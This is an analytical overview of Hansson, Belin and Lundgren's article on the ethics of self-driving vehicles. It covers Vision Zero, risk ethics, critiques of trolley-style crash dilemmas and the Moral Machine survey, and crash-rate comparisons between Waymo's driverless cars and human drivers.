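# Hansson, Belin and Lundgren on the Ethics of Self-Driving Vehicles

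## The article, its authors and the ideas behind it

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least on some roads or in some conditions. Much of the debate about the ethics of such vehicles has focused on an imagined case in which the vehicle cannot avoid a crash and must choose whom to harm. Sven Ove Hansson, Matts-Åke Belin and Björn Lundgren set out to widen the debate in *Self-Driving Vehicles—an Ethical Overview* (2021), published in *Philosophy & Technology*. In the abstract, they call the usual focus "extremely narrow" and the dilemmas improbable.

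They instead survey problems that they consider realistic. Some are political. Strong feelings for and against driverless cars could grow into serious social conflict, and a public that tolerates few accidents from driverless vehicles could delay systems that would have made the roads much safer. Other problems concern how people behave in and around the vehicles. A pedestrian who trusts the fast braking may step out in front of a car, and a child travelling alone may leave the seatbelt off. Advertisers and political campaigns could use data about routes and destinations to reach passengers. If people can pay to travel faster, rich and poor may end up travelling separately. Criminals could hack a vehicle and crash it, or send one off with a bomb on board. Safety will also have to compete with other things people want from a road system.

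Nearly all of these are claims about what may or can happen. An overview of this kind can show that a problem deserves attention, but it seldom shows how likely the problem is. The worry about delay matters only for systems that would in fact reduce the risks.

Hansson is professor emeritus of philosophy at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and a leading researcher in the philosophy of risk. Belin, a traffic-safety specialist, was a senior policy advisor at the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), where he was responsible for developing its Vision Zero Academy. He joined the World Health Organization in January 2022. Hansson and Belin later edited *The Vision Zero Handbook* (2023) with Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and Claes Tingvall. Lundgren, also a philosopher, led the research project that produced the article.

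That project ran in 2019 and 2020. According to the Institute for Future Studies' project description, *Implementation of self-driving cars*, the institute coordinated the work with KTH and the Transport Administration, which funded it under a research programme on Vision Zero, Sweden's road-safety policy. The description already included the claim that the debate about crash dilemmas had led people to neglect other issues, and an overview article was the project's first goal. The article's leading claim was therefore a starting point for the research rather than a result of the survey. The plan also covered more than the abstract, including climate, the environment, the economy and how to judge whether self-driving cars are safer than the relevant alternatives.

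The funder, the Transport Administration, had a stake in the subject because it promotes Vision Zero. Belin had been one of its advisors. These connections are a reason to examine closely any argument that uses Vision Zero as a standard, but they do not discredit the arguments, which readers can assess for themselves.

### Degrees of automation

People use "self-driving" for vehicles that differ a good deal. Engineers and regulators commonly sort them into levels from zero to five. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 paper, explains that the levels correspond to how much the driver has to do, and only loosely to how sophisticated the technology is.

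Driver assistance is at the low end of vehicle automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance to the car ahead and lane-keeping holds the car between the lines, but the human remains the driver and has to watch the road throughout. At level three, the car drives itself in some conditions but can require the human to take over. A level-four vehicle needs no human driver as long as it stays within the area and conditions its makers designed it for. Driverless taxis that serve only part of a city, with no human driver on board, belong at this level. A level-five vehicle is fully automated and can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

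In the handbook's chapter on automated vehicles, Lie, Tingvall and colleagues describe two ways developers have approached the higher levels of automation. Carmakers add support functions to ordinary cars. Other developers start with slow vehicles on predefined routes and gradually let them handle more complicated situations.

The worries in the abstract arise at different points on this scale. A child can travel alone only in a driverless car. But pedestrians may come to rely on automatic braking in cars that still have a human driver, and a road authority can sell access to a faster lane even if no cars are automated. Some of the problems the authors describe are therefore problems of road traffic in general, which self-driving vehicles might make worse.

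### Vision Zero

The Swedish Parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, and Norway and Denmark have adopted similar policies, according to *Responsibility Ascriptions and Vision Zero*, a paper on the policy's ethics. The policy holds that no one should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Trafikverket, in *This is Vision Zero*, calls this an ethical standpoint. It says people take it for granted that accidents should not kill anyone in workplaces, on the railways, at sea or in the air, and it sees no reason for road traffic to be different. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues put the worldwide toll of road traffic at about 1.3 million deaths and 50 million injuries a year, and write that people used to regard the deaths as a necessary consequence of mobility.

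According to Trafikverket, the main problem is whether an accident leads to death or lifelong injury, so the policy targets those outcomes rather than all accidents. It assumes that people will misjudge gaps, look away and drive when tired, and that no amount of training will stop them altogether. Roads and vehicles therefore have to fit human capabilities. At a roundabout, for example, drivers still make mistakes and collide, but mostly at speeds and angles that people survive. For the same reason, the policy gives ultimate responsibility for safety to the system designers, who include road authorities, vehicle makers, regulators and others who shape the road system.

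Critics find the goal too strict to be realistic. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues reply that practical experience has repeatedly shown that the approach reduces deaths and serious injuries. This seems to answer a slightly different criticism, since a policy can save many lives without getting near zero. The editors are also not impartial, because Tingvall played a decisive role in creating the policy when he was the Administration's director of traffic safety. Their better defence is that they use the goal to get road authorities to treat every severe crash as a failure that must not happen again, and an authority can do that without expecting to reach zero.

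This is a demanding standard for self-driving vehicles. If a fleet killed half as many people as human drivers do, that would be a great improvement, but every remaining death would still count as a failure. However, a fleet with more minor collisions than human drivers and fewer deadly ones would do well by this standard.

### When one person may put another at risk

Vision Zero gives road traffic a goal. It leaves open whether, on the way there, it is permissible to expose a particular person to a particular danger, and this is a question on which Hansson had been working for many years before the joint article. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a division of labour that he thinks is mistaken. Moral philosophers mostly discuss actions whose results everyone knows beforehand, and they leave chance to decision theorists. Decision theorists take the value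 *u* of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability *p*, and add up:

expected value = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + …

Hansson disagrees with the view that we can evaluate a risk knowing only how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be if it were certain. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007, revised 2022), he compares throwing a brick down on a person from a high building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. The first act is an attack and the second is reckless, and the moral difference between them is not obviously a difference in probability. It also matters who takes the risk, who profits from it, and whether the people in danger have agreed. If this is right, knowing what a vehicle should do in every crash with known outcomes would still not settle which risks it may impose in ordinary driving. This is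 one reason to doubt how much trolley-style dilemmas can teach.

Hansson accepts calculations of expected damage in some cases. Suppose a region can expect 400 road deaths a year if seatbelts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With numbers this large, chance evens out, and making belts compulsory will mean about 100 fewer deaths. He grants that one can make a case for regulating car safety equipment to minimise expected damage. This is a considerable concession, because a large fleet of self-driving vehicles also produces many small risks.

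Hansson objects that adding up expected deaths ignores fairness to individuals and their rights. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak that only one person can repair, with a 0.9 probability of dying if he goes in. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. Sending him in minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson claims only that a rational decision-maker may refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many readers will disagree, since refusing adds about nine expected deaths. The encyclopedia entry has a less extreme version, in which either one person faces a 0.9 probability of dying or a hundred people face 0.01 each, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.

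Hansson holds that each person has a prima facie right (a right that holds unless something overrides it) that others not expose her to risks to her health or property. Taken strictly, this would forbid nearly everything, since anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that someone there will die. Hansson objects to disregarding probabilities below some limit. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that traditional theories of rights have no such lower limit for harms that are certain, since even stealing a pin is theft. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each resident a veto over each driver. Hansson therefore still has to say when something else may override the right, which he calls the exemption problem.

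Hansson works towards an answer by revising one rule after another. A rule that allows a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it would let a polluting factory endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country profits enough. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would end car traffic in Stockholm, because Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive there. He does gain from an arrangement in which both he and they may drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, someone who lives near one factory and buys the products of another is trading risks with people she will never meet. Hansson therefore considers allowing a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. But this would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. He adds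 a demand for fairness, and ends with "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

In 2004 Hansson called this criterion a preliminary proposal. He kept it in the encyclopedia entry, where he cites work from 2003 and his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He also holds that the right not to be exposed to risk persists even when something overrides it. This makes his position easier to reconcile with Vision Zero, a policy that accepts no deaths, than it may seem. His criterion permits some deadly risks, but if the right persists, those who impose these risks plausibly still owe it to others to keep reducing them.

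An invented town illustrates how far all this departs from adding up harm. There, 80,000 people go by car and 20,000 walk, and everyone's yearly risk of dying in traffic is 1 in 10,000. The town is considering a self-driving fleet, which it can set to drive fast or slowly.

| | Expected deaths, car users | Expected deaths, walkers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Fast fleet | 4 | 4 | 8 |
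| Slow fleet | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Fewer people die in total with the fast fleet, but it doubles the risk for each walker, to 1 in 5,000, while halving the risk for each car user. Under Hansson's criterion, the lower total is not enough to justify this to the walkers. Someone has to show that the arrangement is fair to them and leaves them better off, perhaps because they can use the fleet themselves when they grow old. Otherwise, the slow fleet looks preferable, since it makes no group less safe than before. Car users can reply that three more of them die each year with the slow fleet than with the fast one, while two fewer walkers die. The word "equitable" does not settle this dispute, and Hansson accepts that his criterion needs further specification. The baseline is also unclear. Walkers might be worse off than last year but still better off than in a town with no motor traffic, and so no ambulances.

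The numbers in the table are made up, but the problem is plausible. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that a vehicle's choice of path distributes risk among road users. Giving a cyclist more room, for instance, can mean passing closer to oncoming cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G, and Blockchain*, a 2023 review of the technology, raises almost the same problem as the table when it asks whether fewer injuries overall would be acceptable if pedestrians became more likely than passengers to suffer them.

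The table is also unrealistic because it supplies the probabilities. Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not, and Hansson thinks almost all real decisions are of the second kind. Engineers can treat a component's failure rate as known when they have long records of its use, but for a new type of component they have only expert estimates, which they must keep revising. His example from road safety is the air bag. Before its mass introduction around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and engineers substantially reduced these only by studying real accidents.

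## Why the authors set trolley-style dilemmas aside

In an example Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published in 2016, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car's computer calculates that a head-on collision would kill all five. The car can swerve onto the pavement, but that would kill an elderly man walking there. The passengers have no time to take over. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, quotes this example along with others in which the possible victims include schoolchildren and drunken pedestrians.

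Such examples come from a puzzle that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90 per cent of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10 per cent accepted the push. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the problem of explaining this difference, but writers on self-driving cars have mostly used just the switch version.

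The best-known attempt to make such dilemmas useful for policy is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018. It showed people unavoidable crashes, each with two possible outcomes, and asked which outcome they preferred. The potential victims differed in number, age, gender and social status, among other things, which made about 26 million scenarios possible. According to Hölzer, the survey ran in ten languages and drew 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Respondents strongly preferred saving the young over the old and more people over fewer. They had weaker preferences for saving women and people who obeyed the law.

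Awad and colleagues thought consumers would reject self-driving vehicles if they disagreed with the ethical principles programmed into the vehicles. They hoped the answers to their survey would contribute to "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, objects that preferences can be bad, and that a majority in favour of racist policies would not be a reason to adopt them. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the survey, has since explained that the researchers included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy.

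Hansson and colleagues object that trolley-style dilemmas are improbable and that the focus on them is too narrow. Even if both objections are right, the dilemmas could still be a useful method for working out what vehicles should do. Lundgren's paper from the year before argues against the dilemmas at greater length, partly by criticizing their use as a method.

### How rare the dilemmas are

Lundgren quotes engineers who said in 2016 that they had yet to encounter a trolley problem, and that encountering one would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". He thinks this is too optimistic, because self-driving vehicles will sometimes crash. But only some crashes allow a substantial choice, and he expects those crashes to involve far fewer people than good safety requirements could save.

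Nyholm (2018) argues that crashes in 2016 and 2018 had already made the ethics of crashing a real-world issue. Lundgren calls these examples anecdotal, and at least one of them does not seem to involve a dilemma. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, the problem was that the car failed to detect her, so it was not choosing between her and anyone else.

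Lundgren does not count how many dilemmas occur on real roads, and there is no such count in the crashes Nyholm discusses. It is reasonable to guess that dilemmas are rare, since each example requires several unlikely things to happen at once. Gill replies that rare events can still matter a great deal if the consequences are severe, and that a single fatal dilemma could badly damage public trust. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that dilemmas are unimportant just because they are rare.

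### Outcomes the vehicle cannot know

Nyholm and Smids devised the truck example to criticise the comparison with trolleys. As Davnall notes, they then restate it in terms of probability, so that the passengers are *likely* to survive if the car swerves and the swerve will *most likely* kill the pedestrian. Drawing on Hansson's view that risk raises moral questions of its own, they find a "categorical difference" between trolley ethics and the programming of real vehicles, and Lundgren agrees.

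Some invented probabilities show why this matters. Suppose each passenger has a 0.3 probability of dying if the car stays in its lane and 0.1 if it swerves, while swerving gives the pedestrian a 0.9 probability of dying:

- Staying: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 expected deaths
- Swerving: 5 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected deaths

In the original example, the choice was between five deaths and one. Here the totals are almost equal, and swerving almost certainly kills someone who was in no danger, in order to reduce the risk to five others. A person who approved of swerving in the original example might well reject it here.

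Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in 2020. By Lundgren's account, he argued that choices between outcomes that are certain are not categorically different from standard decisions under risk. Lundgren answers that standard risk analysis only adds up expected utility, which Hansson had criticized for leaving out moral questions. Keeling seems to be right about some principles. If a car should not choose to kill the poorer of two people, it is hard to see why it may choose to endanger the poorer one when death is only probable. But a judgment about cases where death is certain does not settle how to weigh a large risk to one person against small risks to several.

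Another problem with the Moral Machine is that it collected preferences, not principles. Inferring from these what people would want under risk requires assuming something like the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers A to B, the axiom requires her also to prefer a gamble between A and a third outcome, C, to the same gamble with B in place of A. Lundgren points out that people in experiments sometimes violate this axiom. Answers also depend on the format of the survey. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) added time pressure and an option outside the usual two, and got different results.

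Many of the examples also assume that the vehicle knows whom it is about to hit. In one by the philosopher Patrick Lin, it must choose between an 8-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother. Lundgren objects that such a choice would require instant face recognition and retrieval of personal information. Davnall adds that a car cannot tell a drunk pedestrian from an ill one, and that a criminal record is not visible. A crash is over in seconds, so cars would have to collect such information about everyone nearby all the time, which would greatly reduce privacy. Hölzer says that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status.

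This is a strong objection to many of the Moral Machine's questions. It is weaker against the truck example, where the car only has to recognise a truck and a pedestrian and know how many passengers it has.

### From verdicts to driving rules

Lundgren argues that even a complete set of verdicts on two-option cases would be little use to engineers. Real crashes usually involve more options. It is also unclear what general rule follows if most people would save a woman rather than a man. Even 26 million simple scenarios are far too few to cover the situations that arise in traffic. He also thinks we can judge a vehicle's decisions only as part of the whole road system. Under Vision Zero, for example, a vehicle that avoids as many collisions as possible does not necessarily serve the system's goal, since minor collisions matter much less than deadly ones.

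*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, which takes up objections by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, adds that the design of vehicles is partly a political and legal matter. A company that puts cars on the streets of San Francisco cannot ignore the law there the way a philosopher can ignore the legal consequences of pushing someone in front of a trolley.

According to Lundgren, Keeling replies that analysing trolley cases can still help to answer what we ought to do. Lundgren accepts that the cases can be an important tool in normative ethics, but objects that something must be added before the results are useful for policy, and that Keeling does not say what.

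Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, comes close to supplying it. He thinks critics mistake trolley cases for models of traffic, when they are more like laboratory experiments. They let us compare two cases and explain why they seem to call for different answers. In his main example, six people run across a road in front of a car while a seventh waits on the pavement. The first runner clears the car's lane, but the other five do not, and the car cannot stop in time. It can hit the five, swerve one way into the first runner, or swerve the other way into the person on the pavement.

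In a trolley case with three tracks, five people are on one track and one person is on each of the others. Anyone willing to divert the trolley has no obvious reason to avoid either side track, yet driving a car onto the pavement seems clearly wrong. Lawlor explains the difference by saying that the pavement should remain a safe space even if a car could save more lives by driving onto it. More controversially, he applies the same idea to the first runner. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five who followed her would in effect get her killed. He concludes that self-driving vehicles should not swerve when this would put other people at risk.

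Lawlor begins with an improbable dilemma and arrives at a general driving rule that takes account of how the road system separates people from cars. The rule also requires little from the vehicle's sensors, because the car doesn't have to determine anyone's age or who was to blame for being in the road. Although one can doubt whether the middle of a road is a safe space, this is good evidence that dilemmas can be a useful method.

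The dispute continues in Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which defends thought experiments as a "laboratory of the mind" and warns that realistic detail can obscure the moral issue. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that it is permissible to redirect a vehicle to avoid greater harm, but not to use a person to stop it. Hölzer, reviewing the book, accepts that trolley cases illustrate relevant moral principles but objects to basing regulation on them. Regulators need to know how much probabilities should count and how to compare injuries of different severity, and the book sets both questions aside.

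Hölzer also questions some of the book's evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair say that most people want to save the larger group, and cite a study by Bigman and Gray in which participants could also choose to treat everyone equally. According to the book, 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent chose equality. If he is right, the book loses important support for what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding. In the same study, the share who would save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent once equal treatment was an option. Some of the preferences in the Moral Machine may therefore exist only because respondents had to choose whom to save.

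### Braking in a straight line

Davnall also concludes that a car should not swerve, but her argument starts from physics. A car can brake or turn only through the grip of its tyres, and tyres grip better when they roll than when they slide. The largest force a tyre can take before it slides is its limiting friction. Davnall describes this as a budget that braking and steering have to share. In a common simplified model,

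(braking force)² + (steering force)² ≤ (limiting friction)²

so a car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer has at most 80 per cent left for braking.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits her at about 21 km/h. If it uses 60 per cent of its grip to swerve, it moves about two metres to the side and hits whatever is there at about 29 km/h.

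A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with the car's speed. In a study Davnall cites, the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h. A swerving car is also more likely to skid or spin, which endangers the people inside. In another study she cites, a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph impact was 3 per cent in a frontal collision and 25 per cent when the car was struck from the side. A car that brakes in a straight line is also easier for other people to predict and avoid.

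These are good reasons for making braking the default, which Hölzer also recommends, but they do not quite establish Davnall's claim that braking is always the least risky response. In the example above, swerving leaves the car going about 8 km/h faster than braking does. If there were five people ahead and one to the side, many would think swerving was worth the extra speed. Davnall replies that a car may be unable to count people who stand behind one another, that one frail person may be more likely to die than several athletic ones, and that people may jump into the path of the swerve. So the argument depends on what vehicles can detect as well as on friction, and better sensors could weaken it.

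Davnall limits her solution to crashes involving a single vehicle. Braking does little to reduce the force of a collision with an oncoming truck, and she accepts that it may sometimes be safer to mount a low kerb and then stop. Braking hard in front of a truck following too closely can also cause a worse collision. She therefore does not claim to have solved the example from Nyholm and Smids.

### What potential buyers think

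Gill challenges the idea that dilemmas matter less than other issues by surveying potential buyers. The first of two surveys had 1,006 participants in the United States. They read about the benefits and problems of self-driving vehicles, answered comprehension questions, and divided 100 points among ten problems according to how important it was to solve each one before they would adopt such a vehicle.

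| Problem | Average points |
|---|---|
| Whether to harm passenger or pedestrian | 13.8 |
| Bad weather | 12.1 |
| Recognising objects | 11.4 |
| Driving in inner cities | 10.0 |
| Whether to protect young or old | 9.8 |
| Liability for harm | 9.6 |
| Recognising gestures | 9.6 |
| Who pays fines | 8.5 |
| Data privacy | 8.2 |
| Yellow lights | 7.0 |

Respondents rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian the most important of the ten problems, by a statistically significant margin. It was also the only problem whose rating helped predict willingness to buy a self-driving vehicle, and people who rated it higher were less interested. A second survey asked 672 business students in Canada about risk instead of importance, and the same problem ranked first.

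These results are evidence that the public cares about dilemmas. But an even split would have given each problem 10 points, so the lead is modest, and the four technical problems together received 43. Gill explains the ranking by suggesting that people react to how frightening an outcome is and largely neglect its probability. If so, the surveys are better evidence of what might put buyers off than of where regulators could save the most lives.

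Lundgren argues that regulators first have to decide whether self-driving vehicles are safe enough to allow on the roads at all. If they are not, the ethics of crashing has little practical importance. This puts the safety question first, but the case for giving it more attention rests on his further claim that safety requirements affect many more lives, which is plausible even without exact numbers. The arguments therefore support the joint article's complaint about priorities better than they support banning trolley cases from the discussion.

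### Passing a cyclist

Even with dilemmas set aside, the question of who should bear the risk comes up whenever a self-driving car has to decide how much room to give a cyclist while another car approaches. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the ethical questions that such everyday choices raise.

Suppose a fleet makes ten million such passes (all numbers here are invented). If the cars leave a gap of 1 metre, they seriously injure four cyclists and one car occupant. With 1.5 metres, they seriously injure two cyclists and two occupants, and with 2 metres, one cyclist and five occupants. The 1.5-metre gap produces the fewest injuries. Someone who thinks cyclists should not bear so much of the danger from cars might still prefer 2 metres, and the people in both cars might object.

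Gill reports that Bonnefon and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem and regard the classic dilemma as its limiting case. Defenders of trolley cases can fairly say that this was always their subject, but here the choice arises every day, engineers can estimate the probabilities from experience, and they can adjust the gap by a few centimetres.

People may also answer differently when the question is about ordinary driving. In a randomised follow-up to Gill's surveys, participants were more likely to favour passengers over pedestrians when the car was for their own use. In Krügel and Uhl's representative survey in Germany, participants chose between driving manoeuvres and were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The surveys differ in too many ways to show that the type of question changed people's answers.

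The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the other car has gone by. That would reduce the risk to everyone involved, but it would take a few seconds longer and might make a driver behind impatient. How much delay people should accept to lower the risk is also an ethical question, and it doesn't come up in an example that begins when a crash is already unavoidable.

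## How safe self-driving vehicles should be

People usually want self-driving vehicles because they expect them to be safer than human drivers. Lundgren calls this the safety argument. To examine it, he turns it into the condition that society may use the vehicles broadly only if they are at least as safe as vehicles with human drivers. Applying this condition requires deciding which drivers to compare the vehicles with and which harms to count.

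The least demanding standard is the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, so a vehicle can beat it and still drive worse than an ordinary driver who is sober and attentive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter standard, the careful and competent driver. Vision Zero is stricter still, since under it no death or serious injury is acceptable, however badly people drive.

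The first two standards differ considerably. Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicles*, estimate that Sweden would have at least 25 per cent fewer road deaths if nobody drove too fast, and that another 25 per cent of the victims would survive if nobody drove drunk. On these figures, sober drivers who kept to the speed limit would cause roughly half as many deaths as drivers do now. A vehicle that caused 30 per cent fewer deaths than today's drivers would therefore meet the first standard but not the second. It would benefit the people whom drunk drivers would otherwise have hit, but a careful driver who switched to it might increase her own risk.

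Lie and colleagues want travelling in a fully automated car to carry about a twentieth of the risk of travelling by car today, which would bring the risk close to that of trains and planes. They point out that people care more about protecting passengers than about protecting drivers, and in a fully automated car everyone is a passenger.

### Counting crashes or counting injuries

Lundgren uses roundabouts to show that the choice of safety measure can change which road design counts as safer. Suppose a crossroads has 20 crashes a year, 3 of which kill or seriously injure someone, and the roundabout that replaces it has 30 crashes, 1 of them serious (the numbers are invented). The roundabout is 50 per cent worse on the traditional view, which defines safety as the absence of accidents, but three times as good under Vision Zero, which focuses on deaths and serious injuries.

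Lundgren worries that engineers seem to be designing self-driving vehicles to avoid accidents in general, though he grants that this may also be the best way to avoid deadly ones.

He also questions counting only crashes. He cites research that vehicle pollution kills more Americans than traffic accidents do, and the World Health Organization ranks traffic noise second only to air pollution for its effects on health. If driverless cars led people to travel much more, passengers might become safer while people living beside busy roads became less healthy.

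### Compared with which cars

Lundgren thinks present accident rates are a misleading benchmark because human-driven cars could also become much safer. Alcohol locks can stop a drunk person from starting the car, speed controls can keep it within the limit, and other devices can check whether the driver is paying attention. In a later paper, *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles* (2024), he criticises researchers who compared Waymo's driverless taxis with old human-driven cars. He thinks the comparison should include safety technology that is available but not yet widely used, because the policy question is what people should drive in the future.

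Lundgren himself points out, in reply to his objection, that governments do not always enact good policies. Alcohol locks had been on sale for decades when he wrote in 2020, and no country required them in all new cars. The objection is strong when a government is choosing between subsidies for driverless cars and a law on alcohol locks, but weaker when a city is deciding whether to admit driverless taxis next year and nobody is proposing such a law.

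Insurance claims give a partial answer. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The newer cars thus had only about 15 to 20 per cent fewer claims than human-driven cars in general. But this driver assistance does not prevent drunk driving, so the comparison does not cover everything Lundgren has in mind.

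### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, because it publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of these miles with human benchmarks and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo, which produced the research, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

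In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those figures imply roughly 185 crashes, against a human benchmark of about 1,025.

A company has an interest in such results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an outside check in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers. Their main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Companies had to report even very minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have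 called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent.

This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places (Carrier Management, 2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% |
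| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with injuries | 81% |
| Waymo | 270 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% |
| Waymo | 270 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for more severe outcomes, so its cars do better by Vision Zero's measure than by a count of all crashes. The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

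The reduction in crash rates varies widely between cities, so the average may not apply in a particular city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

The study by Teoh and colleagues has other limits. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so the researchers excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. They could not match the human miles by time of day. Many of Waymo's cars were empty, with no passengers to injure, which probably makes the injury rate per mile look somewhat better than it would for full cars. The results apply only to Waymo, since other companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which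 does not require mileage. This brings in the other companies, but cannot show whether their cars crash more or less often than people do.

### What the data can show about deaths

The Institute's data contained no fatal crashes, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lundgren cites a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who in 2016 used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

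P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

A fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 58 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatality. That chance falls to 5 per cent only at 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers.

Waymo has now driven almost that far. However, the calculation works only for a fleet that has had no deaths, and Waymo's figure of 95 per cent combines deaths with serious injuries. The human rate also covers every kind of road, including ones Waymo has hardly used. Once a fleet has had deaths, the distance needed is much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 11 billion miles to show that a fleet's death rate was 20 per cent lower than the human rate, although a larger improvement would take fewer miles to show.

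Lundgren suggests combining road data with simulations and driving tests, since a result is more credible when different methods agree. The large fall in serious injuries is already good indirect evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because a fleet that avoids nearly all crashes causing serious injury is unlikely to have the usual number of fatal ones.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a backlash

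Hansson and colleagues fear that low tolerance for crashes could delay safer vehicles. To illustrate the stakes, suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some country. The driverless vehicles available now would kill 50 a year if they replaced all human driving, and better ones, ready in five years, would kill 20.

| Policy | Deaths, years 1–5 | Deaths, years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
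| Wait for the better vehicles | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Start now, no ban | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Start now, ban after one year | 450 | 500 | 950 |

Without a ban, waiting leads to 250 more deaths than starting now. But if early crashes provoke a ban after one year and delay the better vehicles by five more, starting now saves 50 lives in the first year and then loses 400. If the probability of such a ban is *p*, the expected number of deaths from starting now is 350 + 600*p*, which is lower than the 600 from waiting as long as *p* is below about 0.42.

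So low tolerance can be a reason to delay the vehicles as well as to argue with the public. The example also assumes that the better vehicles will arrive on time without lessons from early use. And it leaves out Lundgren's alternative of making human driving safer. If alcohol locks and speed controls halved the deaths from human driving during the wait, waiting would lead to no more deaths than starting now.

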